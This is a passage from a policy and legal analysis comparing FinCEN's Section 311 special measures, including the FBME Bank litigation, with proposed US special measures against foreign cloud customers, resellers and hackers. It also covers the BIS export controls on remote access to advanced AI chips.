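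An argument based on the major questions doctrine would be weak against a ban on one reseller. It would be somewhat stronger against identity checks across the whole cloud industry, which have less precedent under IEEPA than bans on named foreigners. Even then, it might not win a majority of the Supreme Court. Three of the justices who voted against the IEEPA tariffs thought the doctrine unnecessary in that case, and the three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs.

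### FBME Bank's case against FinCEN

The case of FBME, a Tanzanian-chartered bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, is the best guide to how a court would review a special measure. As far as the judge knew, FBME was the first bank to challenge a Section 311 rule in court.

In July 2014, FinCEN found FBME to be of primary money laundering concern and proposed to ban its US accounts. It said the bank had served the head of an international drug trafficking network and a front company for a Syrian weapons agency, and that a financier for the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had sent money to one of the bank's customers. It also counted at least 4,500 suspicious transfers through US accounts, worth at least $875 million, between 2006 and 2013. After the proposal, US banks closed FBME's accounts and banks elsewhere suspended its dollar accounts.

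**The first rule and the injunction, July to August 2015.** FinCEN issued its final rule against FBME Bank on 29 July 2015, to take effect on 28 August. FBME sued on 7 August, according to FinCEN's *Notice Regarding Imposition of Fifth Special Measure against FBME Bank, Ltd* (2015). By then the government could argue that FBME had no US accounts left to protect. But FBME's lawyer said that Germany's Commerzbank, which held more than $132 million for FBME, would end the relationship once the rule took effect.

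Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the rule one day before it was due to start, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2015). He did not think FinCEN's finding was wrong. His objections came from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions:

- FinCEN had relied on unclassified documents that it never showed to FBME during the comment period. One was an article about a suspicious transfer from an Italian political party, and another was a blog post linking the bank to fake antivirus software.
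- FinCEN had not explained why it banned the bank's accounts instead of putting conditions on them.

Cooper also reasoned that if FBME had already lost its access to dollars, as the government argued, delaying the rule would do little harm to the public.

**The second rule, November 2015 to March 2016.** FinCEN asked for a chance to correct its mistakes. FBME wanted a final ruling instead, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted FinCEN's request and set deadlines in a second *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* opinion (2015). FinCEN released the missing documents, took comments for 60 days and issued the same ban in March 2016. This time it explained that any conditions would depend on FBME reporting honestly, which it did not trust the bank to do.

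**Another return to FinCEN, September 2016.** In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected most of the bank's objections to the second rule but found that FinCEN had not answered several of its comments about suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect that a transaction is illegal. FBME had said that the 4,500 transfers were only 0.55% of its total, and 0.81% by value. It had also argued that such reports cover many legitimate payments, that Cyprus's 2013 financial crisis had made ordinary withdrawals look suspicious, and that FinCEN had not compared it with other banks. Judge Cooper called part of FinCEN's reply "hollow generalities". He kept the rule on hold, without cancelling it, until FinCEN gave a proper answer.

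FinCEN published its answers to the bank's criticisms in December 2016. It said that the total amount of suspicious money mattered more than its share of a bank's business, because judging by share would let large banks launder large sums. It also feared that a published benchmark would give launderers a target to stay under. In April 2017, in *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Mnuchin*, Judge Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with some of the bank's criticisms but found FinCEN's main answers good enough. He entered final judgment for the agency and let the ban take effect, 33 months after FinCEN's finding.

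### What FBME could and could not see

Under these rulings, FinCEN must show a target the unclassified evidence it relies on, unless another law protects that evidence from disclosure. If FinCEN publicly uses an important fact to justify a rule, it must disclose that fact early enough for people to comment on it, even if the fact came from a classified source.

FBME never saw the classified evidence, which Cooper read in private, or the individual suspicious activity reports, which banking law keeps confidential. FinCEN did publish totals from those reports. FBME also asked for a hearing, a decision-maker from outside the investigating staff, and a list of the documents FinCEN was withholding, but the district court refused all three.

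Classified evidence can make it hard for a target to challenge a rule. FinCEN's second rule included a new allegation that FBME employees had hidden information in late 2014, and the bank had no chance to respond during the comment period. Judge Cooper agreed that this was a mistake but decided it made no difference, partly because the classified evidence persuaded him that the allegation was well supported. FBME therefore had to show how it would have answered the allegation without being able to read that evidence.

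The US Constitution also gave FBME little protection. Courts generally do not give a foreign company the right to due process (fair procedures before the government takes its property) if it has no property or presence in the United States. FBME had liens on about 50 building plots in North Carolina, and its lawyer there held about $290,000 for it. Cooper thought these assets were probably not enough, since the rule would not take the liens or the money from the bank. He added that even if the bank had a right to due process, FinCEN's procedures had satisfied it.

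### How much a court defers to the agency

Cooper relied on earlier decisions that call for "extremely deferential" review in matters of national security and foreign policy. He accepted FinCEN's judgement about the danger FBME posed, but he was much stricter about whether FinCEN had disclosed evidence and answered objections.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended another form of deference to agencies when it overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if the court preferred another reading. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means.

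FBME argued that Section 311 required FinCEN to consider what proportion of the bank's business was suspicious, because the statute refers to the "extent" of money laundering. In 2017 the district court called FinCEN's focus on total amounts "reasonable". A judge today would have to decide whether that focus reflected the best reading of the statute. The result would probably be the same, since Judge Cooper saw no reason to read "extent" as FBME did and noted that FinCEN had considered some proportions anyway.

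For cloud services, the change matters most in disputes over the meaning of IEEPA itself. If Commerce said that a country-wide ban did not indirectly regulate informational materials, a court could find its argument persuasive but would not have to accept it. The TikTok judges had already rejected the government's reading while *Chevron* was in force. The change has less effect on disputes over whether a country has "any significant number" of offenders, because a president wrote that phrase, not Congress. Courts can also still defer to Commerce on the facts, such as whether hackers used R's servers.

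### A challenge to a cloud finding

Suppose Commerce publishes a determination that bans R. The two columns below compare R's position with that of a foreign bank facing an account ban under Section 311.

| | Foreign bank | Foreign cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| First official notice | A finding and a proposed rule | The final determination |
| Chance to reply before the decision | Public comments | None required |
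| Unclassified evidence | Before the final rule | A summary with the determination, and probably more during a lawsuit |
| Classified evidence | For the judge only | For the judge only |
| Answers to the target's objections | FinCEN must answer significant comments | No comments to answer |
| Reasons for rejecting a milder measure | Required | Probably required |
| End date | None | 365 days, renewable |

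FBME won temporary victories because FinCEN had withheld documents, ignored the option of imposing conditions and failed to respond to comments. Without a comment period, R could not easily object that documents were withheld or comments went unanswered.

R could still complain if Commerce ignored a milder option. Commerce took no public comments before it listed the TikTok prohibitions, yet Judge Nichols found that it had probably broken the Administrative Procedure Act by failing to consider alternatives, as *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future* reports. So if R had offered to verify its customers, Commerce would be wise to explain why this was not enough.

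R might have a better constitutional argument than FBME. Cooper accepted that a foreign company could claim due process if the government took property the company held in the United States. R's servers in Virginia may hold its own files and those of its customers. If closing the account destroyed those files, R could argue that Commerce had taken its property without a hearing. The argument would be much weaker if the provider let R copy them first.

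The government could protect classified evidence in either kind of case. Cooper believed that no law except Section 311 expressly allows an agency to base a rule on such evidence after public comment. Commerce would not need such a law, because it would make a finding about one target instead of writing a rule. Congress amended IEEPA in the PATRIOT Act to let the government show classified evidence to a judge in private.

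The 365-day limit could help R or frustrate its lawsuit. FBME's case took 20 months from the first filing to the final judgment, so a cloud ban might expire before a court ruled on its legality. The court could then dismiss the case as moot, with nothing left to decide, although judges sometimes make an exception for short measures that the government may repeat. If Commerce renewed the ban, R could challenge the reasons for the renewal.

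### Speed, secrecy and a fair hearing

A procedure that took 33 months, as FBME's did, would be useless against most hackers. Keeping evidence secret also has practical benefits. FinCEN had received a confidential report on FBME from the Central Bank of Cyprus and later asked permission to disclose it. The district court accepted that the government may classify information that a foreign government shares in confidence. Foreign agencies that help the United States trace an attack would probably want the same protection, and published evidence could show hackers how investigators found them.

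FBME won two temporary victories in court, but FinCEN imposed the same ban in the end. The bank did get to read more of the evidence, though, and FinCEN had to correct minor errors, such as the year of a Cypriot fine, and give better reasons for its decision.

Mistakes could be more serious in cloud cases. An account may be in the name of an identity theft victim, who could quickly explain this if Commerce asked.

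Commerce could avoid much of the conflict by restricting an account at once, so that hackers gain no extra time, and hearing from the customer soon afterwards. It could publish the unclassified evidence with its determination, accept a written reply within 30 days and lift the restriction if the reply was convincing. Before banning a whole country, Commerce could take public comments and still act immediately against any hackers it had already identified there.

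## Does the analogy between banking and cloud hold?

Even if the courts let Commerce ban a foreign customer from US cloud services, the ban might not achieve much. Section 311 can ruin a foreign bank because of facts about banking that may not be true of cloud computing. The case for copying it rests on five premises:

1. The target cannot manage without the US service.
2. The US firm can recognise the target.
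3. The government can make its finding before the target has moved on.
4. Firms outside the United States also turn the target away.
5. The gain in security is worth more than the cost to US firms.

Failure to recognise the target is a more serious weakness than the availability of servers abroad. Moving abroad would not help a hacker much if foreign hosts refused anyone US providers had dropped. But nothing makes up for a failure to recognise the hacker, because a provider cannot refuse someone it takes for an ordinary customer.

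Because there are no cloud special measures to study, the evidence has to come from market data, the banking cases and public comments. Commerce received 21 comments in 2021 and, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 522 in 2024. Much of the criticism in 2024 concerned identity checks and reports on AI training, which would have affected many more customers than special measures would.

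### Dependence on dollars and on US servers

The dollar was on one side of 89.2% of currency trades in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). Every trade involves two currencies, so the shares of all currencies add up to 200%. The dollar's share of payments is lower, at about half by value in Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), which covers only payment messages banks send over Swift's own network.

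US companies' share of the cloud market is at least as impressive. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to estimates from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle, SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce together received another 13%.

| Measure | Date | Dollar or US share |
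|---|---|---|
| Currency trades with the dollar on one side | April 2025 | 89.2% |
| Trade finance messages on Swift, by value | May 2026 | 82.5% |
| Payments on Swift, excluding those within the eurozone | May 2026 | 59.1% |
| All payments on Swift | May 2026 | 50.7% |
| Cloud spending, three largest US companies | Third quarter of 2026 | 61% |
| Cloud spending, all US companies with at least 2% | Third quarter of 2026 | 74% |

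These numbers are only weak evidence that a hacker needs US servers about as much as a foreign bank needs dollars, because market shares measure what customers have chosen and give little indication of how easily they could switch.

The furniture importer pays in dollars because the timber company wants dollars, and the timber company wants them because its own suppliers accept them. If Bank A lost its New York account, offering euros would not solve the problem unless the people its customers trade with accepted euros too. By contrast, a hacker can change hosts without anyone else's agreement.

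There are also plenty of other hosts. The non-US companies in Synergy's ranking had about 11% of the market, or roughly $18 billion in a single quarter. All but Germany's SAP are Chinese. The ranking leaves out many smaller hosts, and a hacker may need only a handful of servers. But customers who want thousands of advanced AI chips have fewer options.

Lawful customers often find it harder than hackers to leave a US cloud provider. A company may have years of data with one provider and software that works only with that provider's databases, so moving could take months, while hackers routinely change servers. A ban would therefore disrupt lawful customers more than the hackers it targets.

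The best reply is that hackers want servers in the United States for reasons other than price or quality. Dmitri Alperovitch noted on Twitter that the SolarWinds hackers had used only US cloud infrastructure, Route Fifty's *Trump's last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* reported. He wanted to push hackers offshore because the government could track them more easily there. On this view, the policy succeeds when a hacker switches to a foreign host.

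How much a hacker loses by moving off US servers depends on the attack. Someone who wants to stay hidden in a federal agency's network for months benefits a great deal from a US IP address. A gang that floods websites with traffic can use servers almost anywhere. So most hackers can manage without US servers, though some of the most dangerous would have to settle for worse servers.

### Recognising the customer

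A bank that Treasury names has a licence, a home regulator and a name that appears in payment messages, and it cannot easily change any of them. But even in banking, a named institution sometimes goes unrecognised, as happened when Huione's business continued under the name H-Pay.

A hacker has no licence to lose and can use a new name for every account. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, made this point in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats*, a response to the department's 2021 request for views. It expected hackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind networks of shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified.

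ITIF also said that customers in other countries would be hard to check. Few people have an electronic identity that a foreign company can verify, so a provider's staff would have to examine scanned documents in many languages, without meeting the customer. The provider would also have to check Americans, because otherwise foreign customers could claim to be American.

The 2024 proposal largely let providers choose how to verify identities, as long as their checks could support a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of the customer and of the beneficial owner. The Department of Commerce estimated that the checks would take an employee 20 minutes per account on average. That is unlikely to be enough time to trace a shell company in one country to its owner in another, though it may be enough to compare a passport with a name on a list.

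Several commenters doubted that the checks would work. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major US cloud providers, had "serious concerns" about whether the checks would achieve the order's aims. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called them ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. Both groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks. But some commenters had raised the same doubt in 2021, and the proposal does not explain how a provider would detect a well-made false identity.

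Errors would also be common among rejections because so few customers are hackers. Suppose a provider has one million foreign customers, and 500 of them are hackers using false papers. A check that catches 90% of the hackers and wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else would stop 450 hackers and about 10,000 honest customers. The proposal required providers to give legitimate customers who failed the check a way to resolve the problem, but some would go to another company instead.

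Identity checks can be useful even when they fail to stop a hacker from opening an account. False papers cost money and take time to get. Under the proposal, providers would have kept identity records for two years after an account was closed or last used, so investigators could have searched other accounts for the same document or payment card. Many of the 2021 commenters supported keeping such records across a wide range of cloud services. But these benefits come from section 1 of the order, which covers identity checks. A special measure against a named hacker has an effect only if the provider can match the name to an account.

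Watching what customers do may work better than checking who they are. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider seeking an exemption from identity checks would have needed an "abuse of IaaS products deterrence program" to detect and respond to signs of hacking. Commerce would also have considered whether the provider shared data with others through a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was studying how deterrence programmes could work when it commented on the proposal, and it pointed out the downsides of identity checks (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*). A server that starts scanning thousands of company networks for weaknesses looks suspicious whoever rented it, and the provider can shut it down without a finding from Commerce.

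A reseller is much easier to recognise than a hacker, because it needs a name that customers can find. However, the US provider may not know that a customer is a reseller, since someone could open an ordinary account and rent out the capacity without telling the provider. The Department of Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential.

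### Months of procedure and days of use

FinCEN can take months to write a finding against a bank because the bank's offices, loans and depositors stay where they are in the meantime. Sometimes the announcement alone is enough to bring the bank down, as happened with ABLV.

Suppose a hacker rents a server in Virginia on 1 March, breaks into a company on 5 March and abandons the server a week later. The company notices the theft in April, and investigators trace it to the account in May. Even if Commerce moves quickly, consulting six other agencies and publishing its determination by 15 June, the hacker will have left the server three months earlier. US providers would have to act by 15 July under the proposal's 30-day period, or by 12 December under its 180-day period.

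Commerce could remove the delay after publication by rewriting the rule, but it could do little about the months before publication. A procedure that starts with evidence from the old server will always lag behind a move to a new one.

Supporters could answer that a finding applies to a person rather than a server. A foreign government's hacking unit may operate for years and rent hundreds of servers, so a finding that came too late for one server could still cover the next. This is true, but the unit will rent its next server under a different name. Commerce could help providers spot the unit by publishing its known internet addresses and payment details, but the hackers would read the notice too and stop using them.

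A delay of a few months matters much less against a reseller. If hackers have been using its servers for a year and a half, they will probably still be using them when the determination appears. The provider can close individual servers in the meantime.

The 2024 proposal also included a faster way to cut off foreign resellers, without a finding. A US provider that received evidence of hacking through a foreign reseller, or of the reseller's failure to check its customers, would have had to close the accounts involved in any hacking and end its relationship with the reseller within 30 days. That duty lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

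### Why foreign hosts have little reason to follow

Foreign banks often stop doing business with a Section 311 target to protect their own accounts in New York, but most foreign hosting companies have no such account to lose.

Suppose a Frankfurt bank earns €200,000 a year in fees from Bank A and has business worth €50 million a year that depends on its access to dollars. If it thinks that keeping Bank A creates even a 1% chance of losing that business for a year, the expected loss is €500,000, which is more than the fees, so it should drop Bank A. By contrast, suppose a Frankfurt hosting company owns its servers and earns €200,000 a year from R, the reseller with 2,000 customers. A US determination against R does not threaten the hosting company's business, so it can keep R as a customer and may even gain the business that the US provider has lost.

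A foreign host might refuse a customer for other reasons. Many networks block traffic from addresses with a history of attacks, so a host that tolerates hackers can end up with addresses that its honest customers cannot use. But this gives the host a reason to avoid hackers in general, with or without a US finding. Some cautious hosts would probably treat a published determination as a warning about R, while others would see a customer with few alternatives who might pay more. No published study seems to have measured how often foreign hosts turn away customers that US providers have dropped.

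The question hardly comes up with a lone hacker, because the foreign host sees a new name and payment card and cannot know that a US provider closed the same person's account last week.

Foreign companies that resell US cloud capacity are an important exception. Like the Frankfurt bank, they depend on accounts with US firms. A reseller that supplied R with US servers could lose its own account.

Other governments could create the wider effect by law. In 2021, the European Union was considering requiring online companies to identify their business customers, and ITIF urged the United States to coordinate with the EU. If the main hosting countries barred the same customers, hackers would have fewer places to rent servers.

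### The official cost estimate

In 2024 the Department of Commerce estimated that its proposal would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It used 25 cloud providers for the low estimate and 1,837 companies for the high one.

The extra 1,812 companies are all the firms that the Census Bureau lists as telecommunications resellers. The department included them because any of them might sell cloud services, but it thought most would not be affected, so the high estimate looks too high.

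Another assumption makes the estimate look far too low. The department assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, at about $39 per check. Those numbers may suit a small reseller, but the department also noted that four large providers dominate the market. If each of the four opened one million foreign accounts a year, the checks would cost them about $156 million, almost as much as the department's high estimate of $171.7 million for everything. The real cost could be well above or below that estimate, and the published range does little to show which.

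The estimate covers only the cost of compliance: learning the rules, setting up and running identity checks, updating them, certifying them each year, training foreign resellers and handling reports. It excludes the cost of losing customers, whether they leave or a special measure orders providers to turn them away.

Lost sales could easily be the larger cost. The three biggest US providers had 61% of a $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026, or about $102 billion in sales. Nobody knows how much of that business the rules would drive away, but at that rate a loss of 0.1% would be about $410 million a year, more than twice the high estimate.

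### Warnings of lost business

Industry and its allies have predicted losses since the first round of comments in 2021, when some commenters told the department that the mere threat of special measures would send foreign customers to companies based elsewhere. ITIF explained that the threat might be enough because many foreign customers already worry that the US government could access their data, and a broad power over their accounts would add to that worry. The timing was worse because the United States was then negotiating a data transfer agreement with the European Union. ITIF wanted the Biden administration to rescind the order.

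In 2024 some commenters warned that well-meaning AI developers would choose foreign providers to avoid the identity checks, according to Akin Gump. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" and asked the Commerce Department to reconsider. BSA, a software industry group, wanted a narrower rule that focused on foreign ownership and cost providers less (Friedman, 2024, *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*). Amazon Web Services also raised concerns.

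The Global Network Initiative (GNI) objected for a different reason. It feared that providers would accumulate large amounts of personal data about their customers. ITIF had noted in 2021 that hackers might attack providers to steal the identity documents they collected. If the hackers succeeded, they could use those documents to create more convincing false identities, which would undermine the rule's purpose.

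Most of these commenters had something to lose from the rule, and their warnings are predictions. But some commentators sympathetic to the policy saw the same danger. Alperovitch, who liked the order, said it could be expensive for smaller providers and might lose them foreign business. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were also more favourable to the proposal than most of industry but acknowledged that it had limitations.

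The rule's benefit is even less certain. The department said that the harm from cyberattacks was "undoubtedly high" but that it lacked the data to quantify the rule's benefits. Losses from hacking could be high even if the rule would prevent little of it. To estimate how much it would prevent, the department would have needed to know how many attacks depend on US servers, and how many of the hackers responsible would stop if they lost access to those servers, rather than move elsewhere.

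Critics also argued that the government had better options. The Chamber preferred to encourage providers to adopt good methods of detecting abuse, and ITIF favoured voluntary information sharing between providers and the government. Both options would cost the critics' members and allies less, which is a reason to treat their advice with some care, but neither would depend on recognising a hacker by name.

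ITIF added that special measures were probably unnecessary because Commerce could already restrict cloud exports to named foreign companies through the Entity List, an export control blacklist. This seems too optimistic, because export controls mainly cover things that cross a border, and a US server stays in the country when a foreign company rents it.

### A known reseller

The banking model fits R better than it fits any hacker, because R's business is selling access to US servers. If R bought servers in Frankfurt instead, it would be selling a different product and would lose the customers who wanted a US address. R therefore depends on its US provider much as Bank A depends on New York.

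R also has 2,000 customers who know it by its name and website. It could reopen under another name, as Huione did, but it would have to move those customers over without US providers noticing. Other resellers would risk their own accounts by supplying it.

The cost of acting against R would be modest. If R paid its US provider $2 million a year, the provider would lose at most that much in annual sales and would also have to pay to keep R out. R's honest customers would have to move, which could seriously inconvenience some of them.

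R's dishonest customers would move too, so a ban on R might mostly send hackers to another reseller. It could work better for Commerce to let R keep its account on the condition that it checks its customers and passes on the results. R would have a strong reason to comply, because its whole business would depend on keeping the account. This option has become more valuable since Trump revoked the order that would have required every foreign reseller to check its customers.

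An established foreign company would be a suitable target for similar reasons if its employees hacked competitors from the company's own cloud account. It has a fixed identity, and its ordinary business may depend on software it runs on US servers.

### A lone hacker

A finding against a lone hacker would rarely accomplish anything that the provider could not do faster by closing the account. The hacker can get a new name within a day and rent a new server within minutes. Even if Commerce published the hacker's real name, the hacker would probably never use it on a cloud account again.

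The finding could still have some use as a public accusation, particularly if the hacker worked for a foreign government. But even if cloud providers can't recognise the hacker, prosecutors can make such an accusation in an indictment, and OFAC can freeze the hacker's property in the United States.

### A whole country

Country K had 50,000 direct customers of US providers, of whom 300 were hackers. If the average customer spent $4,000 a year, banning the whole country would cost US providers $200 million a year in sales, or about $667,000 for each hacker. The total is more than the department's high estimate for the entire system of identity checks. Every one of the hackers could still rent a server abroad or pretend to live somewhere else.

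The order gives Commerce reasons to avoid this, such as the harm to legitimate business. ITIF thought the considerations listed in the order would let the Secretary put off special measures indefinitely.

Treasury's country findings are a weak precedent for banning everyone in K, because US sanctions had already cut off most dollar business with Iran and North Korea, two of the three countries still covered. A ban on cloud accounts would likewise do the least harm in a country with very few lawful customers. But in many such countries, sanctions may already keep US providers out, and hackers may already rent servers under foreign names.

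## How the United States came to restrict AI computing power

The 2021 order covers hacking, which doesn't include training an AI model on rented servers. Suppose L, an AI developer in Shanghai, wants to train a language model on 1,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia chip. If L rents them from a US cloud provider and doesn't hack anyone, it hasn't shown the "pattern of conduct" that Commerce needs to impose a special measure. Commerce can't use the order against L even if US officials expect China's armed forces to use the finished model.

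The Biden administration first tried to find out about such training. BIS later tried to restrict it through controls on the chips themselves, which led to the remote access rule of November 2026.

### Reports on foreign training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to notify it when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. Until the department wrote its own technical definition of such models, the order relied mainly on two thresholds. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, and the machines, all in one data centre, had to be able to perform a combined 10²⁰ operations a second.

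An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so reaching the second threshold took about 50,000 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would finish 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, though real training is slower because chips often wait for data. L could have rented its 1,000 chips without anyone having to report it.

BIS included the reporting duty in the January 2024 proposal, alongside the special measures. A provider would have had 15 days to report a training run, giving the customer's name and payment details, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. Foreign resellers would have had to pass on the same information.

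If L had rented 50,000 chips and its provider had filed the report, Commerce would have known about the training run but gained no power to stop it. The model's capabilities would have triggered the report, but a special measure under § 7.307 depended on what the customer had used US servers for. Even if L had released the model and criminals had used it to write malware, L could have argued that it rented the servers for training and that others did the hacking.

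The reports could still have been useful. Commerce could have passed the information to intelligence agencies or warned the provider, which might have dropped L voluntarily. A record of how often foreign companies trained large models on US servers would also have helped officials decide whether they needed a new power.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so no provider ever had to file a report under it, and the government lost its planned way of learning about foreign training runs.

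### Why renting a chip did not count as an export

BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its controls apply when an item moves or gets a new user or use. An export is mainly a shipment out of the United States or a transfer of software or technical information to a foreigner. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a foreign country. When L rents a chip, the chip stays where it is and L receives only the results of its calculations.

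According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a foreigner could use software on a US server remotely without an export taking place, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

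BIS had already dealt with a simpler way around the chip controls, which was to buy through a foreign subsidiary. If a company headquartered in China opened a subsidiary in Japan, a supplier needed a licence to send it advanced chips. But if an independent data centre company in Osaka bought the chips, the controls did not stop it from renting them to the Chinese company.

The Entity List, BIS's export blacklist, had the same limitation. It is the export control most like a special measure, because officials target a particular foreign company, organisation or person. They need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the target has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or may well do so. Suppliers then need a licence to send the target controlled goods, and BIS often refuses. But listing L would not by itself have ended its rental contract in Osaka or Virginia,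 because the rental was not an export.

Listed companies can also buy through affiliates with other names. BIS extended the controls to affiliates in September 2025 but suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

### Attempts to cover remote access

The most direct answer was a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Remote access broadly means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which died in the Senate, and another in January 2026. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, still listed the Act as upcoming legislation.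 If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of some advanced closed models. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, including one for buyers in a group of allied countries.

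Under some of those exceptions, the buyer in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the allied group, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service", according to JD Supra. The Osaka company would have broken this promise by renting its chips to L over the cloud, even if the chips stayed in Japan. If a planned shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, equal to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left.

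Chip companies and allied governments objected to the rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. Until then, as Morrison Foerster explains, companies were unsure about the parts that had written older BIS guidance into law.

The next attempt came in a rule that made it easier for China to buy chips. In January 2026, BIS began to consider case by case whether to license direct sales of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The rule limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory also had to test every shipment before it left. The recipient had to use "rigorous" customer checks to stop unauthorised parties, such as companies under other export restrictions, from using the chips remotely.

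BIS was relying on a foreign buyer to check its own customers, much as a US bank relies on a respondent bank. The arrangement has the same weakness, because the American supplier may never learn who uses the chips. It also covered only chips that BIS had licensed for sale to China, so it did not affect the Osaka company.

In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on the headquarters test, which determines whether a subsidiary in Singapore or Tokyo counts as Chinese when it buys chips. The guidance did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips from an independent owner.

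### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology.

The main control is in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The control depends on where these customers are based, and the data centre can be anywhere, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*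 (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

The BIS rule makes the licence for shipping a chip depend on who will rent it later. If a server maker in Taiwan knows that the Osaka company will rent 1,000 H100s to L, the server maker needs a licence to ship them to Osaka. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, says that the rule treats remote access as an export, but BIS did not redefine "export" to include renting a chip.

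This design lets BIS use its existing authority over exports without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, but it leaves BIS with much less control over chips that have already arrived.

Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The server maker therefore can't escape the rule by refusing to ask who the Osaka company's customers are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. But if L hides behind a convincing front company and the server maker has no reason to be suspicious, the server maker may lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

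L's subsidiary in London counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. A British company does not count as Chinese merely because its founder is Chinese. Some companies move their headquarters out of China but keep Chinese investors. The ownership checks may expose such a company, but whether § 744.24 applies still depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

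The control covers both direct and indirect access, so the Osaka company cannot avoid it by renting the chips to a reseller in Thailand that rents them to L. The drafters of the 2021 order were worried about this arrangement. To comply, the Osaka company must know who its customer's customers are.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. BIS is concerned that L's model could later support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

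### What 12 million TPP means in chips

Morrison Foerster give the threshold for significant computing power as more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing eight-bit calculations:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

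The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold. The same calculation for three generations of Nvidia server chips gives very different numbers:

| Chip | Trillions of eight-bit operations a second | TPP per chip | Fewest chips above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

As chips improve, a customer will reach the threshold with fewer of them unless BIS raises it. At eight bits, the threshold of 12 million TPP equals 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110 was 10²⁰, about 67 times as high.

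TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer with 800 H100s for one day has access above the threshold, while a customer with 700 for a year does not, though the second can do more than 300 times as much computing. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by using fewer chips for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 757 of them, just below the threshold, it would have needed about five months instead of two.

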